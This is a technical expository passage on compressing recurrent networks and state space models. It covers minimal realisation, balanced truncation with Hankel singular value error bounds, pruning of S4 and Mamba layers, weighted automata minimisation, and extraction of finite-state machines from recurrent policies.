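Part of the state is useless if the inputs can never affect it. Suppose two stored values start equal and follow $p_t = 0.6p_{t-1} + 0.2q_{t-1} + x_t$ and $q_t = 0.2p_{t-1} + 0.6q_{t-1} + x_t$. They stay equal, so one value with a recurrent weight of 0.8 can replace both. The inputs never affect the difference $p - q$, which control engineers call an unreachable direction.

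Part of the state is also useless if it never affects the output. Now let only $p$ receive the input:

$$p_t = 0.6p_{t-1} + 0.2q_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad q_t = 0.2p_{t-1} + 0.6q_{t-1}, \qquad y_t = p_t + q_t.$$

The state can reach every point in the plane, so neither value is a linear function of the other. But the output is the sum $s = p + q$, which follows $s_t = 0.8s_{t-1} + x_t$. The difference $p - q$ keeps changing but never affects the output, so it is unobservable, and storing the single value $s$ is again enough.

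For $n$ stored values, the reachable states are the combinations of the columns of $B, AB, \dots, A^{n-1}B$. A direction $v$ is unobservable if $Cv, CAv, \dots, CA^{n-1}v$ are all zero. Higher powers of $A$ add no reachable states and no further conditions on $v$. Removing the unreachable and unobservable parts leaves a minimal realisation (Chahine, Rus and colleagues, 2025, *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*), which means that no linear recurrence with fewer stored values produces the same outputs. The calculation needs only matrix arithmetic, and the reduced model's outputs match the original's exactly for every input sequence of any length.

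This also helps with always-active ReLU neurons, which usually can't be folded away in a recurrent layer. If the inputs in the last example lie between 0 and 1, neither sum is ever negative, so adding a ReLU to $p$ and $q$ changes nothing. The two neurons therefore reduce to one, although the earlier substitution formula removes neither. More generally, an engineer can treat all the always-active neurons in a layer as a linear recurrence whose inputs include the other neurons' values, and minimise that part exactly. The replacement units may have to omit the ReLU, because the new stored values can be negative.

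### Balanced truncation

Training rarely makes a direction exactly unreachable or unobservable. If the output in the last example were $p + 0.9q$, the difference $p - q$ would affect it with a weight of 0.05, and the exact method would have to keep both values.

Balanced truncation removes directions that matter little. It uses two matrices called Gramians:

$$P = \sum_{i \ge 0} A^i B B^\top (A^\top)^i, \qquad Q = \sum_{i \ge 0} (A^\top)^i C^\top C A^i.$$

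Ezoe and Sato (2024), in *Model Compression Method for S4 with Diagonal State Space Layers*, explain both in terms of energy, meaning a sum of squares over time. Driving the state from zero to $v$ takes input energy of at least $v^\top P^{-1} v$. If the inputs then stop, the remaining output has energy $v^\top Q v$.

Neither Gramian is a reliable measure alone. If an engineer stores a state value in units ten times smaller and divides its output weight by ten, the outputs don't change, but the value's entry in $P$ grows by a factor of 100 and its entry in $Q$ shrinks by the same factor. This rescaling doesn't change the eigenvalues of $PQ$. Their square roots are the Hankel singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_n$, which describe how strongly past inputs can influence future outputs through the state. The number of non-zero Hankel singular values is the size of the minimal realisation.

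The method changes coordinates until both Gramians equal the same diagonal matrix, with the Hankel values on the diagonal. It then deletes the coordinates with the smallest values. Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, give the error bound as

$$\lVert \hat y - y \rVert \le 2\,(\sigma_{r+1} + \dots + \sigma_n)\,\lVert x \rVert,$$

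where $r$ is the number of values kept and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the energy. The bound requires a stable recurrence, in which every eigenvalue of $A$ is smaller than 1 in size.

If the Hankel values are 1, 0.3, 0.01 and 0.005, dropping the last two gives a factor of $2(0.01 + 0.005) = 0.03$. For 100 inputs of size 1, $\lVert x \rVert$ is 10, so the output error over the whole sequence is at most 0.3. That is 0.03 per step if the error is spread evenly, but the bound also allows an error of 0.3 at a single step. An engineer can also compute a limit that holds at every step, because the difference between the original and reduced recurrences is itself a linear recurrence. With one input and one output, the engineer feeds this difference recurrence a 1 followed by zeros and adds up the absolute values of its outputs. The sum is the largest possible error at any step for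 inputs between −1 and 1.

In the example with output $p + 0.9q$, the Hankel values are 2.68 and 0.020, so balanced truncation can remove one value with an error factor of at most 0.041. Dropping the $p - q$ term from the output would also leave one value, but with a factor of up to 0.083. Balanced truncation does better because it chooses which combination to keep.

Chahine and colleagues report that the whole reduction takes less than 0.1 seconds for 128 stored values and about 3 seconds for 512.

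### Truncating state space layers

A guarantee is useful only if the discarded Hankel values are small, and in ordinary trained layers they often aren't. Ezoe and Sato truncated S4, an early state space model with fixed matrices, after training it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Its accuracy was 82.2% with 128 stored values in each recurrence, but fell to 50.1%, no better than guessing, with 64. Few of the Hankel values were small, so the theorem's bound allowed a large error.

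Retraining made the truncated models more accurate than the original, and one with 8 stored values reached 84.1%. Truncation provided good starting weights for retraining, but the error bound doesn't apply to the retrained models because they no longer approximate the original.

Schwerdtner and colleagues instead change the original training by adding the sum of all the Hankel values to the training loss. This pushes the model towards layers with a few large Hankel values and many tiny ones. They then truncate without retraining, so the bound applies to every truncated layer. The table compares this method with ordinary training. The sizes after truncation are averages over layers, calculated from the reported truncation ratios.

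| Task | State size before | State size after | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, Hankel penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey CIFAR-10 images | 384 | 77 | 21.1% | 81.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 128 | 26 | 11.1% | 98.9% |
| Film reviews | 192 | 19 | 50.0% | 86.4% |
| Long path puzzle | 256 | 102 | 56.1% | 87.7% |
| Long path puzzle | 256 | 51 | 50.2% | 54.0% |

In the path puzzle, the model reads an image as a sequence of 16,384 pixels and decides whether a path connects two points. Even when trained with the penalty, this model doesn't work with only a fifth of its state. The penalty must be applied from the start of training, because changing coordinates can't alter the Hankel values of a trained layer.

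Chahine and colleagues truncate during training. Their CIFAR-10 model started with 384 stored values per layer and finished with about 93. It reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for the full model and 81.8% for a model trained at the smaller size throughout. It also trained about 1.5 times as fast as the full model. On two other tasks, where small models already did well, the method brought no improvement. As with retraining, there is no bound on the difference between the final model and the one full-size training would have produced.

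Balanced truncation mixes the stored values. *AIRE-Prune* (2026) points out that this destroys the diagonal matrices that make modern state space models fast. Ezoe and Sato, as well as Schwerdtner and colleagues, solve this by diagonalising the smaller matrix afterwards, although it may then contain complex numbers.

### From one layer to a whole network

The bound compares one linear layer before and after truncation, on the same inputs. In a network, the layer's output passes through an activation function and becomes the next layer's input, so after truncation the next layer no longer receives the same inputs.

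In *Layer-Adaptive State Pruning for Deep State Space Models*, Gwak, Moon and colleagues (2024) bound the effect of truncation on the whole network by multiplying the gains of its layers. A layer's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. If truncation causes an error of 0.03 in the first of six layers, and each of the other five has a gain of 2, the bound on the final error is $0.03 \cdot 2^5 = 0.96$. The proof assumes that the activation function never enlarges the difference between two inputs. They apply it to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, but GELU's slope reaches about 1.13, so the assumption fails. Correcting for this would roughly double the bound over six layers.

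A plain recurrent network applies its activation function inside the recurrence at every step. The influence of an old input therefore depends on which neurons are active, so no single pair of Gramians describes it. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) likewise concludes that the classical theory needs adapting to apply to deep nonlinear networks.

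### Recurrences that depend on the input

In Mamba and similar language models, the input also changes the recurrence. Chahine and colleagues explain that the Gramians then depend on the input too. A single pair that works for all inputs may not exist, and they consider requiring one too restrictive in practice. Instead, they average the matrices over the inputs and truncate the averaged system, so the error bound applies to that system and not to the model. On film reviews, this cut Mamba's state from 128 values to about 12 with competitive accuracy. This is weak evidence for the method, because removing random directions worked nearly as well.

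Another problem with a fixed selection is that different texts use different parts of the state. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, measured this in Mamba models and the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba. In the most affected layers, keeping the same half of the state for every passage, chosen by average importance, caused about twice the error of choosing a half separately for each passage. Choosing separately requires reading the passage first, so the comparison shows how much a fixed selection loses but doesn't provide a usable compression method.

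Mamba-2 is simpler because a single factor, $\alpha_t$, multiplies the whole state of each head. *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (Shang, Cao and Han, 2026) uses this to rotate the state without error, since multiplying by a single number works the same way in every coordinate system. Only the truncation afterwards is approximate. The paper estimates Gramians from 4,096 tokens of text.

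Halving the state this way raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.3 points on average, compared with 1.6 for an earlier method that ranks the original coordinates one by one. The models also kept 97% of their ability to recall five-digit numbers from the text. At a quarter of the original size, dividing the state among layers according to the Hankel values preserved 77% of the recall, compared with 5% when the same total was divided equally. Shang and colleagues also found that two allocations can differ by only 2% in perplexity but sixfold in recall, so a model can lose a specific ability even when its average error changes little.

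They state that no guarantee holds for a recurrence that changes over time. For one Mamba-2 layer, though, it is possible to derive a simple bound. The layer writes with the vector $B_s$ and reads with $C_t$, so an input from step $s$ affects the output at step $t$ only through the product $B_s^\top C_t$ and the values of $\alpha$ in between. Suppose the discarded part of $B_s$ never has a length above $\beta$, the discarded part of $C_t$ never has a length above $\gamma$, the length of $x_s$ never exceeds $X$, and $\alpha_t$ never exceeds $L < 1$. Then the output error is at most

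$$\frac{X\beta\gamma}{1-L}.$$

With $X = 1$, $\beta = \gamma = 0.1$ and $L = 0.95$, the bound is 0.2. If either $\beta$ or $\gamma$ is zero, the reduction is exact. A verifier would have to prove these limits for every allowed input. If $\alpha_t$ can come arbitrarily close to 1, the bound holds only for a fixed number of steps.

*Balanced truncation for linear switched systems* (Petreczky, Wisniewski and Leth, 2013) proves an error bound for systems that switch among several sets of matrices. *Model reduction of linear hybrid systems* (2020) describes a family of methods that search for Gramians that work for every set at once. The first layer of a language model has finitely many sets because its vocabulary is finite. But if the matrices depend on the last four tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000 entries, there are about $6 \times 10^{18}$ sets.

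### Weighted automata

A weighted automaton has a starting row vector $u$, a matrix $M_a$ for each symbol $a$, and an output vector $v$. It assigns the number $u M_a M_b M_c v$ to the string *abc*. Its hidden state is the row vector after each multiplication, so reading a symbol updates the state linearly. Having one matrix per symbol is manageable when the alphabet is small.

*Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (Rabusseau, 2018) shows that weighted automata and second-order recurrent networks with linear activations can express the same functions over sequences of discrete symbols. A second-order network's update multiplies entries of the state by entries of the input. If the input has a 1 in the position of the current symbol and zeros elsewhere, this multiplication selects that symbol's transition matrix. *Connecting Weighted Automata,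 Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020) extends the connection to sequences of continuous vectors.

Exact minimisation works as it does for linear recurrences. The search for reachable states starts with $u$ and multiplies it by each symbol's matrix. It keeps a result only if it isn't a linear combination of the vectors already kept, then repeats with the new vectors. At most $n$ vectors can be independent, so with $k$ symbols this takes at most $nk$ multiplications. Running the same search backwards from $v$ finds the unobservable directions.

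For example, an automaton can store three numbers (1, the count of *a*s and the count of *b*s) and output the sum of the two counts. The forward search keeps all three dimensions, but the backward search keeps only two numbers, 1 and the length of the string, because the output depends only on the sum of the counts.

The same search can decide whether two automata are equivalent if we run them side by side and subtract their outputs. If automata with $n_1$ and $n_2$ states differ at all, they differ on some string shorter than $n_1 + n_2$. A ReLU network has no such limit, because its reachable states don't form a linear space that stops growing after a few steps.

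Approximate minimisation uses a Hankel matrix, an infinite table with a row for each possible beginning of a string and a column for each possible ending. Each entry is the value the automaton assigns to the combined string. The matrix's singular values have the same role as in balanced truncation. In *Singular Value Automata and Approximate Minimization*, Balle, Panangaden and Precup (2017) put the automaton into coordinates ordered by these values, remove the last coordinates, and prove how closely the result approximates the original. The method requires the squared values of all strings to have a finite sum. Probability distributions over strings meet this condition, but an automaton that outputs a string's length doesn't.

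A truncated automaton isn't necessarily the best one of its size. Balle, Lacroce and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Spectral-Norm Approximate Minimization of Weighted Finite Automata*, look for the best one, measuring the error by the largest singular value of the difference between the Hankel matrices of the original and reduced automata. *Optimal Approximate Minimization of One-Letter Weighted Finite Automata* (2023) covers automata with a single-letter alphabet, which correspond to linear recurrences with one input and one output. For these, a classical theorem of Adamyan, Arov and Krein gives the smallest possible error, which is the largest discarded singular value. In the example with values 1, 0.3, 0.01 and 0.005, no recurrence with two stored values can have an error factor below 0.01, so the 0.03 that balanced truncation guarantees is at most three times the optimum.

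All of these results start from a weighted automaton. If someone has fitted that automaton to a trained LSTM, the guarantee covers the reduction but not how well the original automaton matched the LSTM.

### Finite-state machines from recurrent policies

The same gap appears when researchers replace a network with a finite-state machine. Previous sections described machines that a verifier checks against a specification. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul and colleagues (2018) extract a machine from a recurrent policy, a network that chooses actions from what it observes, so people can analyse how the policy uses its memory.

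Koul and colleagues first train an autoencoder, a network that encodes a vector and then reconstructs it. Its middle units can take only a few values, so it gives every hidden state one of finitely many codes. A second autoencoder does the same for observations. They insert both into the original network, which then carries a code from step to step instead of an arbitrary vector. If this changes the network's behaviour too much, they can fine-tune it.

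The modified network is a Moore machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends only on its current state. With 64 units of three levels each, it has about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ possible codes, but a table built from recorded runs contains only the codes that occurred in those runs.

Standard minimisation then merges states that no sequence of observations can distinguish. It groups the states by action, then keeps splitting any group whose members move to different groups after the same observation, as in the earlier search for equal neurons. Suppose an extracted machine has four states that count alarms modulo 4, and the policy turns left after an even number of alarms and right after an odd number. Minimisation merges the four states into two, and the smaller machine chooses the same action after every sequence of observations.

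That step is exact, but converting the network into a machine isn't. The autoencoders change the state slightly at every time step, and training only makes this effect small on typical runs. The table may also be missing situations that never occurred in the recorded runs.

In some cases a verifier could prove that the machine reproduces the original network exactly, for sequences of any length. It would have to show, for every code the network can reach, that all hidden states with that code lead to the same action, and that any two of them, given observations with the same code, move to states that also share a code.

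The bit-storing neuron from the previous section, $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$, is an example. Suppose each input is small (between −0.2 and 0.2), large and positive (between 4 and 5), or large and negative (between −5 and −4). Suppose also that the first input is large and that the action depends only on the sign of $h$. The two codes are then the intervals $[0.9, 1]$ and $[-1, -0.9]$.

- From $[0.9, 1]$, a small input keeps the state in that interval, as before.
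- From either interval, a large positive input gives at least $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$, so the state moves to $[0.9, 1]$ or stays there.
- The negative cases are mirror images.

After the first input, this neuron behaves exactly like a two-state machine, although its value can vary continuously. If an input of 1 were also allowed, it could move the neuron from −0.96 to about −0.73, outside both intervals, and the proof would fail.

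### Merging units that behave alike

Merging indistinguishable states is a case of bisimulation, the idea behind Prabhakar's method for merging neurons. *AI in a vat* (2025) applies bisimulation to transducers, machines that turn a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs, possibly at random. Merging all bisimilar states preserves the behaviour exactly, but merging can only combine whole states. The result may therefore be larger than the smallest linear description, just as the automaton with two letter counts needed a sum rather than a merger of equal values.

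Prabhakar also defines an approximate version that allows a limited deviation in return for a smaller network. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (2023) calls two neurons δ-bisimilar if their biases and each of their incoming weights differ by at most δ. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) bounds the difference between a network and its compressed version by merging them into one network and computing its reachable outputs. Both papers concern feed-forward networks.

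In a recurrent network, two units with nearly equal weights can have very different values. For example, the recurrent weights of $p_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.98\,p_{t-1} + x_t)$ and $q_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.99\,q_{t-1} + x_t)$ differ by only 0.01, but if every input is 1, $p$ approaches 50 and $q$ approaches 100. With weights of 0.50 and 0.51, they would approach 2 and about 2.04. An approximate merger therefore needs both a limit on the difference between the weights and a proof that errors fade over time.
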